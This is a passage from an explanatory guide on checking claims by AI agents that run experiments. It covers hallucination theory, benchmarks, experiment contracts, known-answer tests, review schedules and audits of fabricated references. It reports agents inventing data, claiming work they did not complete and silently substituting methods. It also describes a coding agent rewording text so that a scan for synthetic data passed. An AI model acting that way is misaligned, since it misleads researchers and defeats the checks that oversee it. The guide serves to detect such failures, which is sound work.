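# Checking what language models claim when they run experiments

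## What AI-run experiments are and why their statements need checking

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. An agent is a language model that uses tools to take a series of actions, such as searching, running code or operating an instrument, and chooses each next step itself. In an AI-run experiment, a researcher gives an agent a question, and the agent does most of the work of answering it.

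Early examples came from chemistry and biology. *Advancing the Scientific Method with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reviews an agent that plans and carries out chemical syntheses, and another, CRISPR-GPT, that designs gene-editing experiments. Tests of models have since expanded to whole research projects. Artificial Analysis, which produces the factual-recall test *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, also runs FrontierPhysics, in which an agent reviews the literature, runs simulations or analyses, and submits its results with a manuscript. The manuscript reads like any other scientific paper, but some of its statements may be false, and readers can't identify them from the writing alone.

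### One experiment, from question to write-up

In an invented but typical case, a microbiologist asks an agent whether a trace of manganese makes a soil bacterium grow faster. The agent searches the literature, finds several papers on metals and bacterial growth, and fills one gap from memory by writing that the species grows best at 37 °C. It plans a test on a plate with 96 small wells, using 16 wells for each of six manganese concentrations, including zero. It writes a program for the robot that pipettes the liquids. The plate then spends a day in an incubator while a sensor measures the cloudiness of each well every ten minutes, producing about 14,000 readings. A second program fits a growth curve to each well, drops two wells that look contaminated, and compares the groups. The agent then writes a report with references, a method section, and the finding that manganese raises the growth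 rate by 12%.

That short paper contains six kinds of claim, and evidence that settles one kind is often useless for another.

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence that can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled fact | The species grows best at 37 °C | A reference work, a database or a direct measurement |
| Reference | An earlier paper found the same effect in a related species | A catalogue entry for the paper's existence; the paper's text for what it found |
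| Code | The program fits growth curves correctly | A reading of the code, and a known-answer test: a run on a case whose correct result is already established |
| Number | The growth rate rose by 12% | A fresh run of the analysis on the raw readings |
| Account of its own actions | The agent dropped two wells, both contaminated | The trace: the recorded log of the agent's actions, tool outputs and code runs |
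| Conclusion | Manganese makes this bacterium grow faster | No single record; the design, the rival explanations and a repeat of the experiment all bear on it |

Suppose that the bacterium actually grows best at 30 °C, that heat slows it at 37 °C, and that manganese relieves the heat stress. The references exist, the code is correct, a re-run gives 12% again, and the trace matches the method section. The conclusion is still wrong for healthy cells, because of one sentence that the agent wrote from memory on the first day. Repeating the analysis won't expose the error, so somebody has to look up the bacterium's preferred temperature.

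Readers of ordinary papers seldom doubt the researchers' account of what they did. A biologist who writes that she excluded two wells normally remembers doing so. An AI agent generates its method section the way it generates all its text, and the section can differ from the trace, the log of what the agent did. The run can also depart from the plan without the write-up mentioning it, even though the code still runs and the result looks normal. This is called a methodological hallucination.

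### What counts as a hallucination

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Experiments call for a slightly wider definition that covers any statement a model presents as fact that is false or has no support in its sources, data or actions. If an agent reports that it calibrated a sensor but never did, the statement is a hallucination even if the sensor is accurate and every reading is right. Without calibration, the sensor may give wrong readings in the next run.

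*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a distinction by Huang and colleagues between factuality errors, which conflict with verifiable facts about the world, and faithfulness errors, which conflict with the material or instructions given to the model. The wrong temperature is a factuality error. Writing 14% when the analysis printed 12% is a faithfulness error, and checking outside sources will not reveal it.

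### Why models state falsehoods

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known explanation. Three of its four authors work at OpenAI. The explanation has two parts, one for each stage of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers use further examples and rewards to make it answer questions usefully.

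Pretraining produces false statements even if the collection contains none. To prove this, Kalai and colleagues compare writing statements with judging them. Imagine a quiz in which half the items are true statements from the collection and half are errors picked at random from a set 𝓔 of plausible errors. Count the model as accepting a statement whenever it assigns that statement a probability above 1/|𝓔|. If it accepts a fraction *f* of all the errors, those errors together have a probability of at least *f*, so the model will write errors at least that often. But errors make up only half the quiz, so accepting them adds just *f*/2 to the model's failure rate as a judge. A similar argument covers the true statements it rejects, and the result is

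$$\text{error rate in writing} \;\geq\; 2 \times \text{error rate in judging} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;-\; \delta$$

where 𝓥 is the set of valid statements and δ measures how far the model's probabilities, taken over everything it accepts, stray from those of the collection. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero, and the fraction is small wherever there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A birthday has 364 wrong dates.

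The bound applies to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, and not to spelling, which has regularities that a model can learn. If 20% of the birthday facts in the collection appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Experiments involve many facts without a pattern, such as the default value of a setting in one version of a software library or the preferred temperature of an obscure bacterium.

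Post-training could teach a model to avoid such errors by answering "I don't know", but the second part of the argument is that grading rewards guessing instead. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. A model with a 30% chance of being right on each of 100 questions would average 30 points by guessing and get none by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* with each question and deducting *t*/(1−*t*) points for a wrong answer. At *t* = 0.75 the deduction is 3 points (the paper misprints it as 2). The same 100 guesses would then average 30 − 210 = −180 points, so the model would do better to answer "I don't know". A model with an 80% chance on each question should still attempt them, since it would average 80 − 60 = 20 points.

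OpenAI gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Its model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the other 52%. Ranking the models by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

Training on human ratings adds to the pressure from benchmarks. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and that reward models trained on their ratings learn the same preference. This training also makes models tend to agree with their users. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* warns that this compounds researchers' confirmation bias, because a scientist who offers an interpretation and asks for criticism is likely to get agreement.

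Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the whole account. They argue that hallucination comes from the transformer, the network architecture that nearly all current language models use. In their view, a transformer has to continue the text, and it stores associations between words without representing what it does or does not know. Rewarding it for abstaining can therefore only teach it "I don't know" as another pattern of words. They argue that an outside validator does work. Theirs, the Licensing Oracle, checks each claim against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain when the claim fails.

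Kalai and colleagues partly agree, since they also expect errors from any well-calibrated pretrained model, transformer or not. But later measurements count against the stronger claim that nothing inside the model marks the limits of its knowledge. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters just before the first word of a reply. It measured how much more strongly each model favoured starting an answer than starting an admission of ignorance. This difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than chance in all thirty combinations of model and dataset, with an average score of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. Components that favour answering act in the earlier layers of the network, while those that favour abstaining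 act later and are often too weak to reverse the outcome. At least in small models, then, the information is present but often doesn't determine the reply, so better incentives could still help.

It is harder to show whether incentives caused the problem. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to twelve openly available model versions from different stages of training, with 8 to 72 billion parameters. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations made post-trained models fabricate far more, but did not have this effect on models that had only been pretrained. These results fit the idea that training rewarded answers for looking well sourced. But Naboulsi had predicted before collecting data that the rise would be steepest where fabrication was most tempting, and it was not. The models could also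 have produced the same results by simply obeying the request for sources. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", because a proof would require changing the reward during training.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar experiment, though not on citations. Models that earned a moderate reward for "I don't know" gave significantly fewer wrong answers without a severe loss of performance. Incentives therefore affect the rate of wrong answers, whatever share of the original problem they explain. They will not remove the whole problem, because models also repeat misconceptions that are common in their training text, and a model that does so is not guessing.

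*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) raises a more sweeping objection, citing a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can agree with the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system can always decline to answer. A program with a fixed list of answers, a calculator and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate, though it would be of little use for research. The dispute makes little practical difference to someone running an experiment, because on either view current models make false statements that only outside evidence can reveal. A store of known facts, such as the Licensing Oracle needs, cannot contain the result of an experiment that nobody has done before.

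### How often current models do it

AA-Omniscience measures factual errors and declined answers together. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the method. The model gets no search tool and no documents, only a hard question with a short exact answer and an instruction to answer only if confident. A second model then sorts each reply into correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and covers business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences with engineering and mathematics. It yields three figures:

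- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so it runs from −100 to 100, and declining costs nothing.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all replies that are not correct, including partly correct and declined ones.

Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, has the highest accuracy on the list, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. It therefore answered about 79 − 67 = 12 in every 100 questions wrongly. That is more than half of the 21 it did not get right, a hallucination rate of about 57% (between 51% and 63%, allowing for rounding in the published figures).

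Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, is next at 8%. Low rates like these come from declining to answer, which a model can do without knowing very much. In 100 questions, a cautious model with an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 4% would give 50 right answers and 2 wrong ones, for a net score of 48, well below the leader's 67. But only about 4% of the answers it gave would be wrong, against about 13% for the leader. The cautious model may therefore be the better choice for someone who will build three weeks of laboratory work on those answers.

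Progress has been fast. In November 2025 the best net score was 4.8, and only three of 36 models scored above zero. Artificial Analysis has since removed the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, but the leading model still scores 67. Scoreboards have also moved somewhat closer to what Kalai and colleagues asked for. In Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models, accuracy on this test counts for 10% and the hallucination rate for another 5%.

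These figures concern recalled facts, the first row of the table above. An agent with a search tool can look many of them up, and none of the questions is about a model's own code, data or actions. Rates also vary widely with the question. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models had to classify microbes from 200 invented species names and were explicitly allowed to reply "NA". The models classified the invented species in 33.6% of replies, with rates ranging from 0.5% for the small gpt-5-nano to 92% for the worst model. Anyone planning a long experiment can repeat this test in an afternoon with invented names from their own field.

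### How errors add up over a long run

An error rate that would be harmless in a single answer can ruin a long experiment. If each step of a run is right 99% of the time, the chance that 100 steps are all right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If checks catch and repair four in five errors, the error rate per step falls to 0.2% and the chance rises to 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%. Without checks, a 95% chance would require an error rate of only about one in 2,000 steps.

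This arithmetic assumes that errors occur independently, that any one of them spoils the result and that the agent never repairs its own. Each assumption is doubtful. If errors cluster, for example because a run that begins with a misunderstanding goes wrong in twenty places, then more runs are free of errors and the bad ones are worse. If a check tends to miss the same errors as the agent, as it may when the same model does the checking, it will catch fewer than four in five of the errors that matter. Many errors are also harmless, such as a misspelled axis label, which does not change a growth rate.

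Evidence would help most in testing the assumption that agents repair their own mistakes, but there is little of it. Zhang and colleagues report that the chemistry agent copes with unexpected situations better than a planner with fixed rules, which suggests that agents can recover when something visibly fails. But an agent that gets an error message when a program crashes gets no such signal when an incubation temperature is wrong. Errors may also compound. Kalai and colleagues list "snowballing", in which one false statement leads to more, among the causes that earlier researchers had proposed. Benchmark scores don't show how often agents repair errors or compound them. Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research workflows that Artificial Analysis uses in its ranking, passes or fails the finished task, so an agent that made no mistakes gets the same mark as one that made three and repaired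 them.

The timing of checks also matters. If an agent runs the same 100 steps at 99% and must redo the work whenever a check fails, a single check at the end means starting again from the first step after each failure. The agent then needs about 273 steps on average to finish without an error. With a check after every ten steps, it repeats only the last ten, and the average falls to about 111. Both figures assume that every check catches all errors and takes no time. If each check takes up a specialist's afternoon, ten of them may take longer than the steps they save.

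## Before the run: writing down what must be done and what will count as a result

Suppose the agent in the manganese experiment runs short of growth medium and fills 8 wells for each concentration instead of 16. Its report correctly gives the number as 8, so an auditor who compares the report with the code, the data and the logs will find nothing wrong. Only someone who has the original plan, which specifies 16, can see the change.

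*What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (Waks and Glocker, 2026) makes a general argument that reviewers cannot always tell from a study's files alone whether it followed its plan. Two studies could have identical files that lack a certain measurement, even though one study's plan required it and the other's made it optional. Only the first study broke its plan, but a reviewer who sees only the files has to give both the same verdict.

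Eighteen model versions from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also acted as reviewers. Each judged eight sound studies and eight with a planted fault, without seeing the approved plans. Six of the faults left a contradiction in the files, such as a broad claim that rested only on internal data, and 16 to 18 of the models flagged each one. The other two faults were omissions. Two models noticed that a study did not state how it had split its data, and one noticed a missing results file. A simple program that had the plans caught all eight faults, though it also had a rule written for each. The models had instructions to abstain when they lacked evidence, and most of their misses were abstentions. The test therefore can't measure how much the plans alone contributed, but its results fit the argument that omissions are hard to see without a list of what should be there.

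### What to fix in advance

A written experiment contract is a plan that a person approves before the agent starts, in a form specific enough for someone else, or a program, to check. For the manganese experiment it might look like this:

| Item | Possible entry | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the claim | This strain, at this temperature | A conclusion wider than the experiment |
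| Data and minimum size | Sensor readings only; at least 14 usable wells per concentration | Smaller or invented datasets |
| Required components | A growth curve fitted to every well | A simpler stand-in for the method |
| Baseline | Wells without manganese on the same plate | A missing or weak comparison |
| Metric | Maximum growth rate, with a stated margin of error | Choosing the measure after seeing the results |
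| Expected runs | 96 wells, each with an outcome | Failures that disappear from the average |
| Limits on time and computing | Two days; one plate | Runaway costs, and a plan too big to finish |
| Permitted deviations | May repeat a failed reading; may not change the temperature | Repairs that change the question |
| Stopping points | After the plan, and after a trial plate | Building on an early mistake |
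| Permitted failure | "Not measured" is an acceptable entry | Made-up results |

The list of expected runs matters most when some fail. If a plan has 24 runs and 20 succeed, Waks and Glocker would have the report account for all 24, with any retries recorded as further attempts at the same run. They also argue that a contract need not make an agent too rigid to do research, because it should fix the rules for changing course rather than every step. An agent must get a new approval to go beyond those rules, or else label the work as exploratory and make a weaker claim.

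The entry on permitted failure has experimental support. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave seven models 33 tasks in which the only honest response was to admit failure. One task supplied a sensor file with column headings and no data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows, then wrote a maintenance schedule for the machines. When the pressure to complete the task was removed, the share of missing-data runs in which models made up data without disclosing it fell from 20.6% to 3.2%. The models still made up data about as often as before, but admitted it more often. A program that counts the rows before the analysis begins would be a better safeguard against an empty file.

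The report form also needs a place to record failure. *PhantomFill* (2026) describes models filling in required fields for which the input contained no evidence. When given an "insufficient evidence" option, GPT-5.5 used it every time, but nine open models still invented entries in 60% to 100% of cases.

An agent may not keep a plan even when its instructions require one. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents each worked on 15 open research problems, and 128 of the 135 submissions had inadequate records. The required records included a timestamped plan, which the agent had to write before its evaluation. Software outside the agent's control should block the main run until the plan exists and keep a copy that the agent cannot edit.

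### A contract in practice: ABE-Ralph

*Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term "methodological hallucination" and ABE-Ralph, a system in which an agent reproduces published machine-learning experiments under a written contract. The paper's sample contract is for Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR), a method for finding passages that answer a question. It names two collections of questions and a baseline, the keyword-search method BM25. DPR must beat BM25 and should place a relevant passage among its first 20 results for about 78% of questions (73% to 80% is considered reasonable). The contract allows 18 hours on a laptop graphics processor with 8 GB of memory and lists risks such as inconsistent data preparation.

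GPT-4.1 generated this contract, and it has gaps. It permits a "reduced-scale" reproduction without setting a minimum number of questions. It doesn't list the required code components, although one of ABE-Ralph's tests depends on that list. It also requires results within 5% of the published ones, which conflicts with the reasonable range, because a score of 73.5% would be inside that range but too far from 78%. A person should look for such problems before the agent starts, because an agent can exploit them without violating the contract.

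The workflow has eight main steps. The agent reads the contract, then searches for the authentic datasets; it may not create synthetic ones. It finds reference code, writes a blueprint and tries the whole pipeline on 5 to 10 samples, which exposes broken file paths and memory problems using little compute. Then it does the main run, compares the results with the contract and saves any reusable code. If the results fall short, it can try up to three rounds of improvement.

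The data check needs tightening because its strict mode relies on the agent's own report. It stops the run unless the agent's output contains a marker that the data are ready. The improvement rounds also need tightening because they end early if the agent reports that the hypotheses are supported. In a new experiment, that would amount to trying again until the agent got the hoped-for answer. The contract should set the number of attempts, and the report should include them all.

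Yu and colleagues illustrate permitted deviations with a memory failure. A graphics processor runs out of memory while training a model on images of 256 × 256 pixels. An unconstrained agent might shrink the images to 64 × 64, a sixteenth of the pixels. The program would then run, but the experiment would no longer test the method at the stated resolution. ABE-Ralph keeps the image size fixed and lets the agent process fewer images at a time. For example, the agent could replace a batch of 32 images with two batches of 16, and add up the corrections from both before adjusting the model. But batch size can also affect training, as Waks and Glocker point out, partly through statistics that some networks calculate for each batch. The contract should therefore state whether the agent may change the batch size.

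After the run come three tests. The numerical test asks whether the method still beats its baseline (or still loses to it) as in the original paper, and whether its score is close enough to the published one:

$$V_{\text{quant}} = \mathbb{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}(m_t - m_b) = \operatorname{sign}(m_t^* - m_b^*)\big] \times \mathbb{1}\left[\frac{|m_t - m_t^*|}{|m_t^*|} \leq \varepsilon\right]$$

Here *m*ₜ is the method's score in the new run, *m*_b is the baseline's, the stars mark the published values, and ε is the tolerance. Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. With a published score of 0.78 and a tolerance of 5%, a new score of 0.75 is close enough, since it is 3.8% lower. But if the baseline scored 0.76 in the same run, the test would fail because the method would no longer beat the baseline.

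For the logic test, a language model reads the paper's claims and the agent's report and judges whether the experiment supports the claims. The code-structure test parses the program and looks for the components the contract requires, such as a particular layer of a neural network. In principle, a run must pass all three.

The procedures in the paper's appendix are weaker than its formulas. The numerical check only looks for the dataset and method names in the results file, and the final verdict does not use its outcome. The structure check searches for components by name, which cannot show that they work. When Yu and colleagues removed the instructions behind each test in turn, the average score fell by 5.5 points without the logic test, 1.6 without the structure test and 0.7 without the numerical test. They conclude that checking numbers is a poor safeguard by itself. That may be true,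 but this result is weak evidence for it because their numerical check does not compare any values.

### What went wrong in 30 runs

Yu and colleagues ran 30 reproductions in 12 areas of machine learning. The execution rate was 93%, or 28 of the 30, but only 13 runs were free of shortcuts. The other 17 had 33 problems between them, in five classes:

| Class | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Method integrity collapse: the agent drops or replaces the core of the method | 5 | A string lookup took the place of the text generator in a question-answering system |
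| Silent protocol degradation: the agent changes the set-up without permission | 6 | All nine simulated-robot runs crashed, and the report claimed success from a simpler pole-balancing task |
| Scale-driven conclusion inversion: a small experiment reverses the finding | 4 | An image model trained on too little data lost to the older networks that it had originally beaten |
| Quantitative key mismatch: results have unexpected labels | 2 | The results file used "acc" where the checker expected "accuracy" |
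| Incomplete execution: the agent stops early but claims full validation | 16 | An object-detection run had no results for one of the required image collections |

These problems differ greatly in seriousness. A wrong label takes a minute to fix. A reversed finding may come from a small experiment done honestly, but it becomes misleading when the report leaves out the scale. Twelve of the 30 runs had at least one problem from the first three classes, which are the most likely to produce a false conclusion.

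Yu and colleagues blame hardware limits for most of the incomplete runs, but *RECLAIM* gives reason to doubt that more computing would be enough. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) fixed a target result, a tolerance and a computing budget for each of the benchmark's 100 papers before four agents tried to reproduce them. The agents succeeded in 73 of 400 attempts, and the failed attempts used only 29% of their budget on average.

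The team that built ABE-Ralph evaluated it with their own tests and scoring and reported no independent check of the 13 clean runs, so the number of missed shortcuts is unknown. The paper is also inconsistent. An appendix describes the question-answering failure differently, as a generator that answered from memory when its search failed, and the DPR run is an example of mismatched labels in one table and a clean run in another. Agents still took shortcuts when they had contracts, but because all 30 runs had one, we can't tell from the counts how many shortcuts a contract prevents. In a comparison of systems, ABE-Ralph scored 58.8 out of 100, against 51.0 for the coding agent Claude Code with equivalent written instructions.

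A new discovery is harder to check because it has no reference paper. The numerical test has no published value to compare against, and ABE-Ralph skips the code-structure test. It relies instead on an outside program that scores the solution. ABE-Ralph matched or beat the best known result on five of 23 such tasks, but a good score does not show that the method was sound.

### Planting known-answer tests

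Known-answer tests can partly replace the missing reference. In the manganese experiment, someone could generate artificial readings before the agent writes its analysis program, with one plate where manganese raises growth by exactly 12% and another where it does nothing. The program has to recover both answers. A third plate with too few usable wells should yield "cannot tell". *VERITAS* (2026), a system that tests hypotheses on medical images, includes all three kinds of case, and they exposed different weaknesses. The strongest model correctly identified 98% of the cases with too little data. But when a hypothesis had the direction of an effect backwards, the model often answered "inconclusive" when the right answer was no.

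Who makes the test data also matters. Zhou (2026), in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance*, has one agent prepare artificial signals in advance, labelled as synthetic, to test code that another agent writes. A program then rejects any reported number that comes from synthetic data. In one session, the signals had not been prepared. The lead agent told the coding agent not to invent any, then itself wrote a test containing two made-up tables. An automatic scan flagged the word "synthetic", the coding agent reworded the text, and the test passed the scan.

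Zhou also planted 65 defects in the pipeline's code to see what the checks would catch. Automatic checks stopped all four wrong-result errors that had a suitable test, but none of the 15 whose tests missed the error. A second model read the code and caught all 15, but it also rejected 40 of 69 correct changes, mostly on the grounds that their tests were incomplete.

Reproducing a published result is another form of known-answer test. Zhou's pipeline measured 14 properties of X-rays from the black hole system Cygnus X-1. Every measurement agreed with the published value within three standard errors, but all ten related to the degree of polarization were too low. A related project traced the offset to the way the analysis weighted events. A contract should therefore set both a tolerance for each number and a rule for errors that all fall in the same direction.

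These tests should come early and cover parts of the method, not just the end result. The most common agent error that Salunkhe and colleagues found, in 63 of 400 runs, was writing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. When there is no paper to compare against, Zhou checks that the program gives the same answer twice, that splitting and recombining the data changes nothing, and that results agree with trusted routines. A method can pass such tests and still be wrong, as the scalar correction in "What a specialist checks, and what specialists miss" shows.

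### Where to put review points

In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared seven review schedules for an agent that takes a project from idea to paper in 23 stages. They tried each schedule on ten machine-learning topics and accepted papers that scored at least 5 out of 10.

| Schedule | Review points | Valid papers | Accepted papers | Average score of valid papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
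| No review | 0 | 8 | 2 | 4.03 |
| Literature, design and final draft | 3 | 10 | 5 | 5.03 |
| Before the experiment only | 3 | 8 | 3 | 4.28 |
| After the experiment only | 3 | 6 | 3 | 5.08 |
| Six targeted decisions | 6 | 8 | 7 | 7.27 |
| Ends of phases | 8 | 7 | 3 | 4.86 |
| Every stage | 23 | 10 | 5 | 5.19 |

The six points targeted for review were the choice of literature, the hypothesis, the experimental design, the analysis of results, the draft and the final quality check. Early reviews made experiments feasible, for instance by cutting a design from 240 combinations to 60. Late reviews limited the claims to what the evidence supported but could not supply results the experiment had failed to produce.

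The ranking is suggestive at best, because with ten topics, seven accepted papers against five could easily be chance. The interventions were scripts, not live reviewers, so the experiment leaves out reviewer fatigue, a major drawback of frequent review. The paper's text gives 19 interventions for the targeted schedule and 29 for the step-by-step one, but its table gives 6 and 23.

Real reviewers get tired. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points over time among 241 people reviewing code from the agent Copilot. The code may have improved, but the reviewers' comments suggested that they were also paying less attention. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts under time pressure. This is a problem for the adaptive option in AutoResearchClaw, which pauses less often at stages where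 the researcher usually approves, so it could remove reviews where the researcher has stopped reading.

When a run has too few reviews, an obvious failure can continue to the end. In one unreviewed run, Liu and colleagues' agent compared eight ways of validating a model and got the same result, zero, for all of them. An automatic check flagged the identical results, but the run continued and the agent wrote a paper. The system's check for fabricated values passed the numbers because they were real. A warning like the one about identical results should stop the run until a person has dealt with it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports that agents often identify a flaw correctly and then do nothing about it, so leaving the decision to the agent is risky.

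A sensible schedule puts reviews at decisions that are hard to reverse. *MatHarness* (2026), for example, describes a materials-science project with human approval at nine points where the research could take different directions. The manganese experiment needs fewer reviews: one for the plan, one after a trial plate, one before the conclusion, and another whenever the agent asks to depart from the contract. The first takes the least effort and may be the most useful, because a microbiologist who reads the plan can question the mistaken temperature of 37 °C before the plate goes into the incubator.

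## Checking references, quoted findings and claims of novelty

A microbiologist can question a growth temperature from her own knowledge. Most of what an agent takes from the literature is less familiar, and checking it means going back to the papers. The cheapest checks come first:

1. Look up the cited work to see whether it exists.
2. Compare the title, authors, venue and identifier with the catalogue entry to see whether they all belong to that work.
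3. Read the passage that should support the agent's sentence.
4. Search for contrary work that the agent left out.
5. If the report calls a finding new, search for earlier descriptions of it and ask people in the field.

Software can do much of the first two checks, but it makes mistakes in both directions.

### Looking up a reference

In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models led to no publication. Version 2 of the paper, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), withdrew that figure in November. Of the 9,012 scholarly references that İlter could check in the same 50 papers, 13 (0.14%) were fabrications.

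Most of the original 17% came from errors in extracting references from PDF files. When the extraction lost the space after a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers register for a paper, the program looked up the DOI joined to the next word and recorded a broken link. Other supposed references were probably scraps of tables and captions. Of the 939 citations that version 1 counted as phantoms, 652 were real works, 208 matched nothing in the papers' bibliographies, and none was a fabrication. The program also extracted no citations from 16 of the papers, which contained nine of the 13 fabrications.

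For version 2, İlter took the bibliographies from the papers' source files instead. If a reference has a DOI, the new program first looks it up and compares the registered title with the cited title. Next it tries the reference's identifier on arXiv, the server where many researchers post papers before peer review. If neither identifier confirms the reference, the program searches Crossref and OpenAlex, two large catalogues of scholarly work.

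Two titles match if they are at least 85% similar, letter by letter, and partly match between 50% and 85%. Every important word must also have a close counterpart in the other title. Without that rule, "Effects of magnesium on the growth of soil bacteria" would match the same title with "manganese" in place of "magnesium", since the two are about 90% similar.

The program never treats a failed lookup as evidence that a work doesn't exist. It records "not found" only if every search ran and returned nothing similar. If a catalogue failed to respond, it records "not checked". One catalogue, DBLP, refused automated requests throughout the audit. Even a completed search can miss a real work, and İlter later found 19 real publications that the catalogues did not list.

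The first pass sorted all 9,281 references, and İlter then reviewed the doubtful ones:

| Outcome of the first pass | References | Fabrications found on review |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 8,645 | Not reviewed |
| Real work with a wrong identifier | 41 | Not reviewed |
| Partial match | 277 | 8 |
| Not found, or identifier of a different work | 49 | 5 |
| Web pages, software and similar, or not checked | 269 | Left out of the rate |

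The program flagged the 49 references in the fourth row as possible fabrications. Only 5 of them were fabricated, a precision of about 10%. İlter eventually found 13 fabricated references in total, so the program's recall was 38%. The other eight looked like minor discrepancies because their titles resembled those of real papers. Finding all 13 meant reviewing 326 entries, about 25 for each fabrication.

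The true number may be higher than 13. The first pass compared titles but not authors, so a real title with invented authors would have counted as verified. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of papers on computing education, describes such a reference, which had a real title and the correct venue but four wrong authors and an impossible page number. İlter's margin of error, 0.08% to 0.25%, is also too narrow, because it was calculated as if the references were independent, but 11 of the 13 fabrications came from two papers.

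### Chimeric references

Nine of the 13 were chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications into a citation for one that does not exist. One survey cites "ContrastiveMix: Overcoming Code-mixing Dilemmas in Multilingual Spoken Language Understanding", a long paper by Lin, Chen and Liu at NAACL 2024, a conference on computational linguistics. The conference did publish a paper on ContrastiveMix, but it was a short one by Do, Lee and Hwang about searching for information across languages. A reader who searches for "ContrastiveMix" will find a real paper from the right conference and may not notice that the cited authors and topic are wrong.

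Following the identifier doesn't always help. Two of the chimeric references had the correct arXiv identifier of the paper they distorted, so the link would have led to a real paper on the right subject. Comparing authors works only if the search finds the real paper. When İlter added an author comparison, it flagged 67 references, of which four were fabrications and only two were chimeric. Five other chimeric references had titles so altered that the search no longer found the originals. Someone has to open the catalogue entry and compare all the details.

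If an agent used a search tool for its report, the trace should contain the records the tool returned, and a program can compare each bibliography entry with them. An entry that matches no record may have come from the model's memory, so a person should check it first. Whoever runs the program should also give it a known-answer test by adding a few invented references and a few obscure real ones to the list and seeing whether it can tell them apart.

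### Why published rates differ so much

Audits may report the share of references that are fabricated or the share of papers that contain a fabrication. In İlter's audit, 0.14% of references were fabricated, and four of the 50 surveys (8%) contained at least one fabrication. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 fabricated citations that the detection company GPTZero found in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. They came from 53 of the 4,841 papers scanned, or 1.1%. The share of papers with a fabrication was thus about seven times higher among İlter's surveys, but these averaged 186 references each, so there were more chances for a false one. If the NeurIPS papers averaged 50 references (an assumption, since the analysis starts from the flagged citations), their rate per reference would be about 0.04%, and the gap would shrink by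 half.

How often fabricated references appear also depends on when the papers were published. The Next Web reports that a study in *The Lancet* of 2.5 million biomedical papers found a fabricated reference in one paper in 2,828 in 2023, and in one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports nearly 300 affected papers at three computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them from the most recent meeting. At SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference, the count in *Testing Our Foundations* rose from 3 references in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

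The much higher figure from Naboulsi's experiment, 56.7% for post-trained models, is for citations taken straight from a model. Published reference lists also include entries that people chose, and authors and reviewers have had a chance to remove false ones. Reviewers evidently miss some, since three to five experts had reviewed each of the NeurIPS papers.

Finally, audits differ in whether they count everything a program flags or only what a person confirms. The computing education audit confirmed 30 of its 464 initial candidates, or 6%, close to the 10% precision of İlter's first pass. A rate based on unconfirmed flags could therefore be more than ten times too high.

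These rates don't predict what a particular agent will do. An agent may invent many references if it writes them from memory, but should invent almost none if it copies them from a catalogue. The Chain-of-Evidence audit, covered in "Comparing the report with the code, the data and the logs", gives phantom-reference rates for AI research systems.

### Penalties for false references

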